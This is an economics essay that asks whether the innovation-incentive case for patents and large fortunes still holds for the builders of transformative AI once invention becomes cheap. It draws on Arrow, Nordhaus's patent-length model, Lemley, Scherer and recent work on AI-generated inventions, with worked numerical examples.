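# Whether innovation-incentive arguments for rewarding builders survive the end of scarcity

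## Why innovators are rewarded, and what the end of scarcity would change

The innovation-incentive argument is that a society should let innovators make large gains because the prospect of those gains leads to inventions that nobody would otherwise make. It is the usual economic case for patents, and people also use it more loosely to defend the fortunes of technology founders and investors. It depends on two assumptions that have held throughout history so far: inventing is hard, and there is always more to invent.

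Transformative AI would put both in doubt. The term means AI that can do most economically valuable work, including research, and so change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Such a system could invent things with little or no human help. If so, it is not obvious that its builders (the founders, staff and owners of the firms that develop it) need a vast share of the resulting wealth for progress to continue.

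### Why markets may produce too few ideas

Suppose a firm spends $100 million finding a better battery design, and each battery then costs $50 to make. Rivals take one apart, copy it, and also make it for $50. Competition pushes the price down towards $50, and the firm never gets its $100 million back. If its managers expect this, they may not fund the research.

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the problem its classic form in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He treated invention as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Information costs almost nothing to pass on, and any buyer can reproduce it and compete with the seller. A buyer also cannot judge its value until he has it, and by then he has it for free. The inventor's difficulty in capturing the value of his invention is now known as the appropriability problem.

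Arrow expected free markets to underinvest in research for two further reasons. First, research is risky, and nobody can sensibly insure it, because a firm insured against failure would try less hard to succeed. Second, an idea costs the same to find however many people use it, so once it exists, the best price for society is zero, which pays the inventor nothing. He thought the shortfall would be worst in basic research, whose results are mainly used in other people's research.

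Arrow also tentatively suggested that incentives are biased against big inventions. An inventor whose new process cuts production costs slightly can charge a royalty equal to the whole saving. If the process cuts costs drastically, the most profitable price is lower than the old one, so customers keep part of the benefit and the inventor captures a smaller fraction of the good the invention does. That seems to strengthen the case for rewarding AI's builders, though Arrow's model leaves out any harm an invention might do.

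Arrow argued that people use an invention too little to the extent that property rights succeed in rewarding its inventor. He proposed that government, or some other body whose decisions do not depend on profit and loss, finance research instead.

### Four ways of paying for invention

Clancy and Moschini's *Incentives for Innovation* discusses patents, prizes and contracted research such as grants. A fourth incentive is ordinary profit, earned without special legal help.

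A patent gives an inventor the sole right to an invention for a fixed number of years, which lets the inventor charge more than a competitive price. According to Cuntz, Fink and Stamm (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, the main attraction of patents is that people at the frontier, who know most about the opportunities, choose what to work on. The drawback is deadweight loss, the value lost when a monopoly price keeps out buyers who would have paid more than the good costs to make. If a pill costs $5 to make and sells for $100, a patient who would have paid $60 goes without, and the $55 of value the sale would have created is lost.

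A prize avoids this, because the sponsor pays for the result and can then let everybody use it. IPdigIT's *To induce innovation should we praise the prizes* (2014) gives two famous examples: the British Parliament's 1714 prize for measuring longitude at sea, and a French prize for preserving food, whose winner established the method still used in canning. But the sponsor has to know what to ask for, and the competitors carry the risk. The economist C. J. Hitch described a prize-like scheme in a comment on Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps had aircraft makers build prototypes with their own money and gave the winner a production contract, while the losers lost what they had spent. Once a new aircraft or missile cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, Hitch thought it evident that no company could take that risk.

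Grants and research contracts move the risk to the funder by paying for the work in advance. They suit basic research, where nobody can specify the result beforehand. They also weaken the motive to succeed because the researcher gets paid either way, although a poor record makes the next grant or contract harder to win.

Innovators also earn ordinary profit. A firm with a head start, a well-kept secret or a good sales force can earn back its research costs before imitators catch up. Cuntz and colleagues report survey evidence that firms often find these methods more important than patents, though patents matter most in the life sciences and lead time matters most in electronics. The wealth of AI's builders seems to come mostly from the expectation of such profit, since they own shares in firms that investors expect to stay ahead. So the question about builders is mainly about how much of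 an enormous profit the owners should be able to keep, and only partly about patent law.

### The argument in steps

Put as premises, the innovation-incentive argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Finding a valuable invention costs a great deal, and the attempt often fails.
2. Rivals can copy a finished invention cheaply, so under open competition the inventor cannot recover that cost.
3. There are valuable inventions still to find.
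4. The prospect of larger gains leads people to find more of them.
5. The extra inventions are worth more than the rewards cost everybody else.
6. Therefore society should let innovators make large gains.

Premise 4 is a matter of degree. Economists use the elasticity of innovation to measure how much research or invention rises when the reward for it rises by a given amount. If the elasticity is close to zero, doubling the reward roughly doubles spending but produces little additional innovation.

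Suppose six households on a street each offer $20 to have their driveway cleared of snow, and five teenagers agree to clear one each. A sixth would do it only for $30. If the households raise the offer to $30 for everyone, all six driveways get cleared, and the total bill rises from $100 to $180. Clearing the sixth driveway adds $80 to the bill because the other five teenagers each get an extra $10 for work they would have done anyway.

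Economists call an invention marginal if its inventor would not have made it for a smaller reward, and inframarginal if the inventor would have. A marginal invention is like the sixth driveway. The comparison is imperfect because the extra $50 for the first five teenagers only moves money from some neighbours to others, whereas a longer or stronger monopoly also prices some buyers out. Budish, Roin and Williams (2016), in *Patents and Research Investments*, set out this trade-off, following William Nordhaus's 1969 model of patent length. Stronger protection leads to marginal inventions but adds deadweight loss on all the inventions that people would have made anyway. They suggest that if most software would be written without patents but most new drugs would not be developed without them, drugs should have longer patents.

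Some very important inventions seem not to have depended on large rewards. Arrow (2012), in *The Economics of Inventive Activity over Fifty Years*, recalled that many of the people who created the concepts behind modern information technology, including the internet, made relatively little money from it. He also described a family of drugs that now provides the best treatment for the deadliest form of malaria. A group of Chinese scientists developed them from ancient medical texts, published under a collective name and filed no patents, so neither wealth nor fame can have been the motive. Reed College's *Appropriability and Incentives for Innovation* reminds economics students that even people who love the work have to earn a living. That is true, but the incentive argument as applied to AI is about fortunes, which are much larger than a living.

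### Incentive and desert

The malaria researchers also show how the incentive argument differs from claims about desert, which people often confuse with it. Many would say that those scientists deserved a great reward for what they had contributed. The incentive argument, however, justifies a reward only by what the reward will bring about. Since the scientists did the work without any prospect of riches, that argument gives no reason to have offered them any.

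The incentive argument can also support rewarding people who may deserve little credit for the results, such as an investor who funds a laboratory purely for the return and understands nothing that goes on there. If the laboratory would have closed without the money, the argument can support paying that investor handsomely.

This matters for AI's builders because a change in the facts affects the two claims differently. If someone deserves a share of the wealth for having built transformative AI, they still deserve it after machines have taken over research. But a payment works as an incentive only if it can still bring something about, and paying for an invention that already exists can do that only by changing what later inventors expect.

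### Three things "the end of scarcity" can mean

People who talk about the end of scarcity may have any of three changes in mind, and these bear on different premises.

One possible change is that goods become cheap to produce. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1930 that the economic problem might be solved, or at least within sight of solution, within a hundred years. Temple Law's *Competition Law for a Post-Scarcity World* describes a modern version in which software, 3D printing and online sharing bring the cost of one more unit close to zero. This mainly affects premise 5, because when another copy costs nothing to make, any price shuts out somebody whom the seller could have served for free. The article also warns that firms with few costs left to cut have more reason to collude, or to lobby for rules that keep goods artificially scarce. But cheap goods do not by themselves defeat the argument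 for rewarding innovators, because Arrow was worried about products that are expensive to devise and nearly free to copy.

The threat is more direct if inventions become cheap to find, because premise 1 would no longer hold. Cuntz and colleagues imagine AI replacing human inventors altogether. They argue that if innovation consisted only of inventing, with no equipment to buy beforehand and no product to develop afterwards, invention would be a free public good and would need no incentive. They doubt that those conditions will hold, since drugs would still need clinical trials and AI systems themselves can be costly to run. Transformative AI is also a very expensive invention itself, so premise 1 could still hold for building it, even if it fails for nearly everything it goes on to invent.

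The third possibility is that nothing important remains to invent, a condition known as technological maturity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) mentions a world in which technology "may approach the ultimate physical limits" in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a paper about who should own advanced AI. Premise 3 would then be false, and so would premise 4, because rewards cannot encourage inventions when none remain to be made. Maturity might arrive long after invention becomes cheap, or never. If it does arrive, a claim on a fixed share of the world's wealth could keep paying its holder long after the last invention it might have encouraged.

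### What is at stake

The rewards for building AI are already large. After Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, went public in November 2026, its seven co-founders together held stock worth about $142 billion, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their personal holdings, but the pledges are not legally binding.

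Bostrom considers a long-run future in which AI opens up the resources of space, and compares owning 1,000 galaxies with owning "a paltry 10 solar systems". Either would satisfy nearly everything a person could want for its own sake, many times over. He adds that if one person with 1,000 galaxies gave away 0.1% of them, everybody now alive could have 10 solar systems. That gift would be one galaxy of roughly 100 billion stars, or about a dozen stars for each of eight billion people.

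Bostrom uses the comparison to discuss whether people need a larger stake in AI firms, but it also bears on premise 4. If 10 solar systems would satisfy a builder, it is hard to see how much harder they would work for the other 1,000 galaxies. Bostrom notes that many people also want positional goods, whose value lies in having more than others. The larger prize might strongly motivate these people, but it would motivate them to outdo their rivals, which need not involve inventing anything useful. He also warns that the bonanza may never come, for instance if other claimants to those resources exist, and that beforehand it may not seem realistic enough to comfort anyone.

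These arguments lead to five positions on the builders' share. The first is that the incentive argument no longer applies once machines can invent cheaply, because nobody needs the promise of a fortune to do what costs almost nothing. The second is that the argument survives in part, since someone must still pay to build and run the AI and to test, approve and manufacture what it invents. The third is that builders and their backers took risks because they expected large gains, and a society that takes those gains away afterwards will find it harder to get anyone to believe its promises again. The fourth is that a huge share for whoever arrives first rewards dangerous racing, because it encourages builders to put speed ahead of care. The fifth is that builders should instead be paid through prizes, buyouts or agreements to share the winnings, so that good work still earns a reward but winning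 outright matters less.

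## The case that the argument lapses when invention becomes cheap

Patent economics has an exact version of the idea that nobody needs a fortune to do what costs almost nothing. Nordhaus (1967), in *The Optimal Life of a Patent*, treated patents as one possible remedy for the cheap copying that worried Arrow, and his later work asked how many years of monopoly an inventor should get. If AI makes inventions cheap to produce as well as to copy, his model implies that patents should become very short and, in the limit, disappear. Several legal scholars and economists have argued for moving in that direction. It is less clear that this conclusion applies to the builders of AI, because a share in an AI company differs from a patent in ways that affect the calculation.

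### How long a patent should last

In the version of Nordhaus's 1969 model that Budish and colleagues use, a firm looks at a possible invention and decides whether to pursue it. Six quantities describe the invention:

- *c* is what the attempt costs.
- *p* is the chance that it succeeds.
- *π* is the yearly profit of a firm with a monopoly on the invention.
- *T* is the number of years before the invention becomes obsolete.
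- *V* is its yearly value to society, meaning buyers and sellers together, when firms compete to sell it.
- *M* is its yearly value to society when only one firm sells it.

The difference between the last two, *V* − *M*, is the deadweight loss each year.

The government chooses the patent term, *t*. The firm earns monopoly profits until the patent expires or the invention becomes obsolete, whichever comes first, so the number of profitable years is the smaller of *t* and *T*, written min(*t*, *T*). The firm goes ahead if

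*p* × min(*t*, *T*) × *π* ≥ *c*

In words, the chance of success times the years of monopoly times the yearly profit has to be at least the cost. If the firm does go ahead, society can expect to gain

*p* × [*T* × *V* − min(*t*, *T*) × (*V* − *M*)] − *c*

This is the value of the invention over its useful life, minus the cost of the research and the deadweight loss while the patent lasts.

Budish and colleagues simplify the mathematics by assuming that the firm pays the whole cost at the start, gets its result at once and stops earning any profit the day the patent expires. They also assume that the yearly amounts grow at the rate at which people discount the future, so a year of profit counts the same whenever it comes and there is no need to calculate present values.

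Suppose an invention is certain to succeed, costs $60 million to develop, earns a monopolist $10 million a year and stays useful for 20 years. It is worth $25 million a year to society under competition and $20 million under monopoly. The firm needs six years of profit to cover its cost, so it would not develop the invention under a five-year patent. With a six-year patent, society gets $500 million from the invention over its life, minus $30 million lost to monopoly pricing and $60 million spent on research, for a net gain of $410 million. A longer patent would only reduce that gain. With a 20-year patent, the deadweight loss rises to $100 million and the net gain falls to $340 million.

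But a government has to set one term for many inventions. Suppose a second invention has the same numbers except that it costs 120, so it needs a 12-year patent. Extending the term from six years to 12 brings in the second invention, which increases society's gains by 320, but adds another 30 in deadweight loss on the first. The extension is worthwhile in this case, but not if there are 11 cheap inventions for every expensive one, because six more years of monopoly on the cheap ones lose 330.

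The best term balances these two effects, so it depends on the elasticity of innovation, which economists have found very hard to measure.

### What happens when AI cuts the cost

Suppose AI cuts the cost of the first invention from 60 to 0.5 and nothing else changes. The firm now needs a twentieth of a year of monopoly, or about 18 days, to cover its cost. If the government leaves the patent term at six years, the firm collects 60 over that time, while buyers are 90 worse off than they would have been under competition. The difference of 30 is deadweight loss, which is unnecessary because the firm would have made the invention for a one-month patent.

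| Cost of invention | Patent term | Firm's profit after costs | Deadweight loss | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 years | no invention | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 6 years | 0 | 30 | 410 |
| 60 | 20 years | 140 | 100 | 340 |
| 0.5 | 18 days | 0 | 0.25 | 499.25 |
| 0.5 | 6 years | 59.5 | 30 | 469.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 years | 199.5 | 100 | 399.5 |

An invention needs a patent of at least *c* / (*p* × *π*) years, which is its cost divided by the yearly profit the firm can expect. If AI cuts every cost to a hundredth, every invention needs a patent only a hundredth as long. A term just long enough for the invention that needs the longest patent then brings in all of them, and any longer term is pure loss. As costs approach zero, so does the best term. At zero cost, firms would invent without a patent, so the innovation-incentive argument no longer justifies granting one.

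This depends on costs falling faster than profits. A machine that invents quickly may also make its own inventions obsolete quickly. If the invention that costs 0.5 is useful for only two weeks before the machine finds a better one, a monopolist would earn less than 0.4 from it and so would not develop it. A longer patent would not help, because nobody would want the invention after those two weeks. Yet under competition it would be worth almost 1 to society, nearly twice its cost. Cheap but short-lived inventions like this would need some kind of support other than longer patents or larger fortunes.

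Rapid replacement could also change which kinds of inventions firms pursue. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models firms that use AI to invent by combining existing knowledge. In its simulations, stronger and longer protection tends to encourage radical combinations of distant ideas, while firms that expect rivals to displace them soon prefer small improvements. This is a reason not to eliminate patent protection on the basis of Nordhaus's model, in which the firm never chooses between a bold project and a safe one. The reason is weaker if AI becomes so cheap to run that a firm can try both.

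The model of Budish and colleagues also leaves out cumulative innovation, in which inventors build on earlier inventions. Including it would probably strengthen the case for short patent terms, because an inventor who improves on a patented product needs the patent owner's permission to sell the improvement. Machines that produce improvements every day would need such permission far more often than people do.

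### Lemley on abundance

The legal scholar Mark Lemley reached a similar conclusion before AI could invent much. In *IP in a World Without Scarcity* (2015), he considers what happens to intellectual property (patents, copyrights and similar exclusive rights) when technology makes most things cheap. The internet had already cut the cost of copying and distributing information to about zero. Lemley expected 3D printing, synthetic biology and robotics to do something similar for physical goods and services. People would download a design and make the item locally.

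Lemley argues that intellectual property makes ideas artificially scarce, and that only the incentive argument can justify this. If creating has become cheap, and people like doing it anyway, there is less need for the artificial scarcity. He rejects what he calls the classical view, that such a world needs more intellectual property because the appropriability problem would affect almost everything people make.

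Cheap copying makes profits vanish quickly without legal protection, as the classical side fears, but a firm that created its product cheaply has little to recover. In the patent model's worked example, copying is free once the patent ends, and 18 days of protection are still enough. Lemley's conclusion therefore seems right where the cost of creating falls roughly as far as the cost of copying. It does not follow where only copying has become cheaper, as with a film that costs $200 million to shoot and almost nothing to stream.

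Lemley's main evidence is the internet. Copyright owners filed 50,000 lawsuits and won several stricter laws without stopping piracy, while people produced more works of every type than ever before, often many times more. This shows that creativity can flourish without effective protection when the tools are cheap. But cheap tools would have raised output either way, so the evidence doesn't show whether people would have created more or less if enforcement had worked, or by how much. The number of works is also a poor measure of their quality.

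Lemley also compares intellectual property to the way governments once regulated airlines, trucking and telephones. Governments often kept competitors out because they could not imagine the industry surviving otherwise, but deregulation showed that the market could provide many of the services better. On this view, the free market should be the default, and anyone who wants an exclusive right should have to show why it is needed. Lemley does not expect intellectual property to disappear entirely. In the later *Scarcity, Regulation, and the Abundance Society*, he and Deven Desai add AI to the list of technologies of abundance and suggest that "special things happen when costs approach zero".

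Beebe (2019), in *Intellectual Property Law and Post-Scarcity Society*, doubts Lemley's claim that intellectual property lets people cling to scarcity in a world that no longer demands it. Beebe suspects that the world will always demand scarcity, because people use rare things to set themselves apart. On this view, if technology gets rid of the old scarcities, people will invent new ones and use intellectual property law to maintain them. The law may well develop this way, but that would not support the incentive argument, since a right that exists to keep handbags exclusive does not lead anyone to invent anything. Beebe also describes this social role for the law as separate from encouraging innovation.

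### Proposals for a world of invention machines

Osborn, Pearce and Haselhuhn (2015) argue in *A Case for Weakening Patent Rights* that a perfect patent system would match each reward to the invention's development cost, with a small incentive for a Post-it note and a large one for a prescription drug. Nobody can run such a system, partly because working out the right reward for each invention would cost too much. But they think the internet, cloud computing, 3D printing and synthetic biology have cut the cost of innovation so much that lawmakers should weaken all patents by at least 25% to 50%.

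A reduction of 25% to 50%, made entirely by shortening the patent term, would cut the usual 20 years to between 10 and 15. Osborn and colleagues consider this politically difficult, and recommend much higher fees for keeping a patent in force in its later years. Owners whose patents earn little would then let them lapse. But the most profitable patents, which are often those that keep out the most buyers, would stay in force. Osborn and colleagues do not derive the 25% to 50% figure from a measured fall in costs. They chose it partly because a change that large would be enough for people to notice and study.

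Those proposals concern people with better tools. The argument goes further with an invention machine, an AI system that produces new inventions with little or no human help. *AI-Generated Inventions*, a talk by de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman (2022) at the World Intellectual Property Organization, summarised the case against patents on what such machines invent. On this view, machines do not need an incentive, and although the people who build them may, a patent on the machine itself would provide it, so there is no need to let them patent everything the machine produces.

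They set out the argument to disagree with it, mainly because somebody still has to pay for turning an invention into a product, but they accept much of it. The article that followed, *AI-Generated Inventions* (2024), concedes that a patent on every output seems like a windfall, because at some point the total reward will far exceed what it took to get the machine built. It concludes that the need to encourage invention does not by itself settle whether the outputs should be patentable.

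The article also raises a problem with abolishing such patents. Patent applicants must publish how their inventions work. Without patents, the owner of an invention machine might keep its results secret, and other researchers could not learn from them. So a term of zero could leave the public with less knowledge than a short term would, even if every invention were free to make. The seriousness of the problem depends on the invention, since a firm can hide a manufacturing process for years but can hardly hide the shape of a tool it sells in shops.

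Gaétan de Rassenfosse, an economist at the Swiss university EPFL, has since made the case for lapse more forcefully. In *Patents after the Invention Machine* (2026), he argues that the main problem is that new candidate inventions are becoming cheap to generate in large numbers, which the debate over whether a machine can legally be an inventor misses. Patents then risk becoming "distortionary windfalls". This is close to the fifth row of the table above, where the windfall is the 59.5 that the firm keeps and the distortion is the 30 that nobody gets. De Rassenfosse asks whether society should use patents to encourage AI-generated inventions at all. He makes an exception for industries such as pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, where bringing an idea to market remains very expensive.

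The premise already holds better in some fields than in others. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the cost of generating one more scientific idea as approaching zero, while physical testing stays expensive. They expect the fastest progress in fields where a computer can check the result. The case that the argument lapses should therefore apply to those fields first.

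*Artificial Inventorship*, a paper from the 2024 machine-learning conference ICML, also assumes that AI requires no incentive to invent, but would keep patents in a weaker form. It proposes "scalar" protection, under which a patent becomes weaker as the AI's contribution to the invention grows. A person who used AI only to check calculations would get nearly full protection, and a firm whose machine did nearly everything would get very little. The paper claims that this would give the public better access to inventions without reducing their supply, and would make it easier for others to build on them. It would also stop dominant firms from claiming long monopolies in fields they know nothing about just because they own the machines.

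Tying protection to human effort has some precedent. Shekhar (2020), in *Artificial Creations*, observes that patents demand more ingenuity than copyright and also give stronger protection. But the firm's condition in the patent model depends on the cost of an invention, not on who had the idea. Someone who thinks of a clever bottle opener in the shower has contributed all of the ingenuity at no cost, while a firm that spends $200 million on computing to find one new catalyst may have contributed hardly any. Scalar protection would give the bottle opener the stronger patent, although the catalyst is the one that would not exist without a reward. It works as intended only if machine-made inventions are also the cheap ones. It would also tempt firms to exaggerate how much their employees did, which a patent office would find hard to check.

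### What a head start already pays

In Nordhaus's model, a firm without a patent earns nothing, because rivals copy the invention immediately. Scherer (2015), in *First Mover Advantages and Optimal Patent Protection*, argues that the model leaves out most of what protects innovators in practice.

Rivals need time to notice that a product is succeeding and more time to develop their own version, which sometimes costs as much as developing the original. Customers often regard the first brand as the best and will pay extra for it. In industries such as aircraft and semiconductors, unit costs fall with experience, so the firm that starts first has lower costs for some time. Where only a few large firms can survive, each also has to innovate because it fears a rival will do so first and take its customers.

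Scherer simulated how much difference this makes. In the model, a firm chooses how much to spend improving a product, and the improvement raises what customers will pay. When patents were the only protection, the best patent term for society was six years in the largest of three markets, eight in the middle one and 14 in the smallest. Scherer then removed the patents, let imitators in after two to four years and had the innovator lose 10% to 20% of its market share each year after that. In half the runs, the innovator always kept at least 30% of the market, as some pioneering brands do.

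In that half, the firms that did any research spent 86.3% of what would have been best for society. With the best possible patent term, the figure was 87.2%. So a head start did almost as well as an ideal patent, except that some firms gave up. In 10 of the 54 runs without patents, all in the smallest market, no amount of research was profitable. Scherer therefore suggests five-year patents as the norm, with full-length ones for very small firms and for applicants who can show they need them.

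These are simulations with invented numbers, and Scherer presents them as a first step. They still bear fairly directly on AI, because the failures all came where the market was too small to cover the cost of the research, and the market for transformative AI would be about as large as a market can be. The first firm to build it might also use its system to improve the next one, which would lengthen its lead. But if rivals could match a leading system within a few months, assuming a lag of two to four years would be much too generous, and the head start would be worth less.

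If the head start is worth a lot, it rewards the builders without any action by a legislature. This makes the argument harder to use against large fortunes. Lemley and Scherer recommend that the state stop granting monopolies, but not that it take away profits a firm earns without one, and AI's builders earn most of their profits without a monopoly from the state.

### From a patent to a share of the future

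The stock that AI's builders own lasts longer than a patent and covers more. Osborn and colleagues quote the clause of the US Constitution that lets Congress grant inventors exclusive rights "for limited Times", but a share in a company has no expiry date. It also entitles its owner to part of whatever the company earns, including from inventions that nobody has thought of yet.

Obsolescence also limits the value of a patent. In the worked example, a patent that lasted forever would be worth no more than one that lasted 20 years, because after 20 years the invention is useless. Most companies become obsolete too. But a firm's founders would hold a claim on part of the world's wealth that never becomes obsolete if their firm came to dominate an economy run by AI, or if they sold their stock while it was valuable and bought a share of everything else.

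The firm's condition can be applied to such a claim. Suppose that building transformative AI costs its backers $2 trillion and has a one-in-four chance of success, and that success would bring them 2% of the output of a $100 trillion-a-year economy, or $2 trillion a year. Four years of that income would be enough to cover the cost, because a one-in-four chance of $8 trillion is worth $2 trillion. If the claim instead lasts for a century, successful builders receive $200 trillion for something they would have done for $8 trillion. Even nervous investors who wanted three times the minimum would need only 12 years.

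These sums still assume that yearly amounts grow as fast as people discount them. Real investors usually discount distant money much more heavily, so making a claim last longer adds less to their incentive. Scherer used a discount rate of 12% a year, at which a promise of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $12 today. If a claim pays the same amount every year, the first 20 years account for about 90% of its value at the start. Ending it after 20 years would remove only about a tenth of the incentive and free everybody alive after that from the claim. Being able to sell the stock early makes little difference, because the buyer will also discount the distant profits.

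Later payments from a share of a fast-growing economy might not lose value in this way, because they could grow as fast as anyone discounts them. But the early payments would then also be worth so much that a few years of them could repay almost any cost. So whether the builders' income grows quickly or slowly, making their claim permanent adds very little incentive to build AI.

Scherer's simulations with patents support the same conclusion. Firms spent more on research as patents became longer, up to about 12 years in the largest market and 18 in the smallest. Beyond that, spending levelled off, even for patents of infinite length. This is partly because Scherer assumed that research stops improving a product beyond a certain point, though something like that is presumably true of most products.

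Competition between inventors further weakens the case for long rewards. Scherer cites calculations by McFetridge and Rafiquzzaman of the best patent term under two extreme assumptions. If a single firm does the research, as in Nordhaus's model, the best term averages 21.2 years. If rivals chase the same invention until their combined spending uses up all the profit, it averages 0.8 years, because a longer patent then mostly leads to duplicated research. Scherer calls both extremes unrealistic, but the 21.2-year figure fits transformative AI poorly because several firms are trying to build it at the same time.

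In one important respect, the patent model gives less reason to object to long-lasting rewards for builders than for patent holders. A patent that lasts too long does harm by raising the price of the invention, whereas a share of wealth need not affect any price. If *V* and *M* are equal, the deadweight loss is zero however long the claim lasts, and the $192 trillion of unnecessary reward in the example is only a transfer, like the extra pay for the snow-clearing teenagers. A calculation like Nordhaus's adds up everyone's gains and counts a dollar as equally valuable whoever has it, so by that measure an unnecessary fortune does neither good nor harm.

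That defence has two weaknesses. First, competition drives prices down towards costs, so a firm can keep earning enormous profits only if something holds its competitors back or it owns something scarce, such as the best computing facilities. If its competitors are held back, its prices are probably too high, and the deadweight loss returns. Second, when a reward is not needed to get anything invented, part of the $192 trillion could instead pay for the cheap but short-lived inventions that patents cannot support, or go to people to whom another dollar means more than it does to a trillionaire.

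The AI itself is expensive to build, so the case for lapse does not show that its builders should get nothing. The closest equivalent to patenting the machine and leaving its output free would be a reward that covers the cost and risk of building the AI, plus a decent margin, and then ends. A permanent share in everything the AI invents is closer to a patent on every output, without the expiry date that real patents have.

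## The case that invention still has to be paid for

In Nordhaus's patent model, the best patent term falls to zero only if the cost of inventing does. Defenders of large rewards argue that much of this cost remains. Somebody has to pay for the invention machine, and somebody has to turn its inventions into products. Computing power, energy, laboratories and trial time stay scarce, so something has to direct them towards the better projects. Status stays scarce too, so people have a reason to keep wanting money even when they have plenty of everything else. These claims all have some merit, but the need to pay for invention doesn't necessarily justify giving the builders of AI a vast share of the world's wealth.

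### Where invention was cheap by late 2026

Costs have fallen furthest in fields where a finished idea needs little further work. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. A proof needs no factory, clinical trial or regulatory approval. A computer can check this one step by step, and anyone may use the result for free.

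Software is similar. Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) describes how GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the program behind its coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of new code in about three and a half months. One engineer drove most of the work, with a team in support, and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. At $250,000 a year per person, a team of eight would have cost $2 million to $4 million, compared with $120,000 plus a few months of wages for the rebuild.

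These cases fit the argument for lapse well, but they are favourable ones. Nobody can patent a theorem, so patent profits never paid for mathematics. GitHub wanted the new program for its own use, so it didn't need to sell it to recover the cost. A drug or a new kind of battery requires further spending after someone has the idea.

### The machine and its output

*AI-Generated Inventions*, by de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman, rejects the comparison between a machine that invents and a machine that makes screws. Somebody who patents a screw-making machine gets no extra protection for the screws, which might suggest that a patent on an inventing machine would also be enough. But rivals can copy an invention, whereas they have to buy or make any screw they want.

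The article suggests treating the machine and everything it invents as one "mega invention", with a high fixed cost and a low cost for each further result. If a machine costs $50 billion to build and produces 10,000 useful inventions, each has to bring in $5 million on average to cover that cost, although producing one more costs almost nothing. If competition pushes the price of every invention down to the cost of producing one more, the builder can't recover the $50 billion, which is the appropriability problem applied to the machine instead of a single invention.

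But if the machine produces a million inventions, each needs to bring in only $50,000, and patents on all of them become the windfall that the article concedes. The article still argues that patents have some appeal, because more fruitful machines would earn more. It also predicts that further inventions will eventually have so little value of their own that they are worth patenting only because a larger portfolio gives its owner more market power. It cites work by Choi and Gerlach in which one firm's larger patent portfolio makes its rival less willing to develop a new product.

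The owner of an invention machine can also earn money without patenting its output. The owner can charge other people to use the machine, which is how AI companies earn much of their revenue now, or use the inventions in its own products before anyone else knows about them. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), Anthropic took in $17 billion that quarter and made an operating loss of $567 million, so its customers covered about 97% of its operating costs.

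Fortune also reports that Anthropic has committed to a much larger sum in future spending, about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, although that rate was 12 times the rate a year earlier. Investors would hardly support commitments on this scale unless they expected a return.

How much they need back depends on the risk and the wait. Suppose investors spend *C* now and wait *n* years for a result, which has a chance *p* of being a success and otherwise pays nothing. If they want an average return of *r* a year, a success has to pay

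*C* × (1 + *r*)^*n* / *p*

With *C* at $895 billion, a wait of ten years, a one-in-four chance of success and the 12% return that Scherer used, the required payoff is about $11 trillion. Covering the cost of AI therefore doesn't necessarily mean paying its backers modestly. But the sum is limited, at about a ninth of one year's output in a $100 trillion economy. Paying 2% of that output each year would clear it in about ten years, even with 12% interest on the unpaid part.

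The assumptions mostly overstate the payment investors would need. The money will be spent over many years, much of the computing will serve paying customers, and a firm that fails to build transformative AI may still have a good business. But the necessary payment depends heavily on the chance of success. At one in 40, it would be $111 trillion, more than the whole economy produces in a year. Early backers of AI companies may well have faced odds like that, though they put in much less money.

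The $11 trillion would go to whoever put up the $895 billion. A founder's stake is mostly payment for other things, such as work, judgement and the risk of joining a company that might have failed. Those may deserve a large reward, but we can't work out how large from the price of computing power.

A government could in principle pay for the machine in place of private investors, but no ordinary research grant would be large enough. *Is Bayh-Dole Good for Developing Countries?* (So et al., 2008) reports that American universities, hospitals and research institutes received $43.58 billion from research funders in 2006. Anthropic's commitments alone are about 20 times that, before allowing for inflation.

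### Turning an invention into a product

De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman think the case for patents is stronger once the machine has produced an invention. They separate the cost of invention from the cost of commercialization, which means turning an invention into a product in use. Commercialization includes refining the design, expanding production, finding customers and, for medicines, testing safety and effectiveness in people.

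If an invention belongs to everybody, firms might not develop it, because any firm that pays for development has to compete with firms that didn't. *AI-Generated Inventions* compares free inventions to air, which nobody can normally sell. A Swiss company sells cans of mountain air, but only because clean air is scarce where its customers live. On this view, a firm won't pay to develop an invention unless something, such as a patent, makes it scarce.

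Medicines are the clearest case. A new drug commonly spends six to eight years in human trials and review, and most candidates fail. Suppose a drug costs $300 million to discover and $700 million to test, and AI cuts the discovery cost to $3 million. The total falls from $1 billion to $703 million, so a firm that needed ten years of monopoly profit to cover its costs still needs about seven. AI could save more by picking candidates that are less likely to fail. If twice as many passed their trials, the testing cost per successful drug would fall by about half.

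Cheap invention might even make development harder to fund. Patent offices refuse patents on inventions that are already public or that would be obvious to a skilled person in the field. The article points out that machines could publish vast numbers of possible inventions, and that examiners may start to assume that every skilled person has an AI. Either change could leave a promising molecule without a patent, while its trials would cost as much as before.

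### What the old federal patents can show

*AI-Generated Inventions* draws evidence from the United States before 1980, treating public research organizations as an earlier kind of invention machine. The public had already paid for their inventions, and the government usually kept the patents and refused to give any company exclusive rights. Fewer than 5% of the 28,000 patents held by agencies had been licensed, compared with 25% to 30% of the patents the government had let companies keep. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 then allowed universities, other nonprofits and small businesses to own inventions made with federal money and to license them exclusively. University patenting and licensing revenue rose afterwards.

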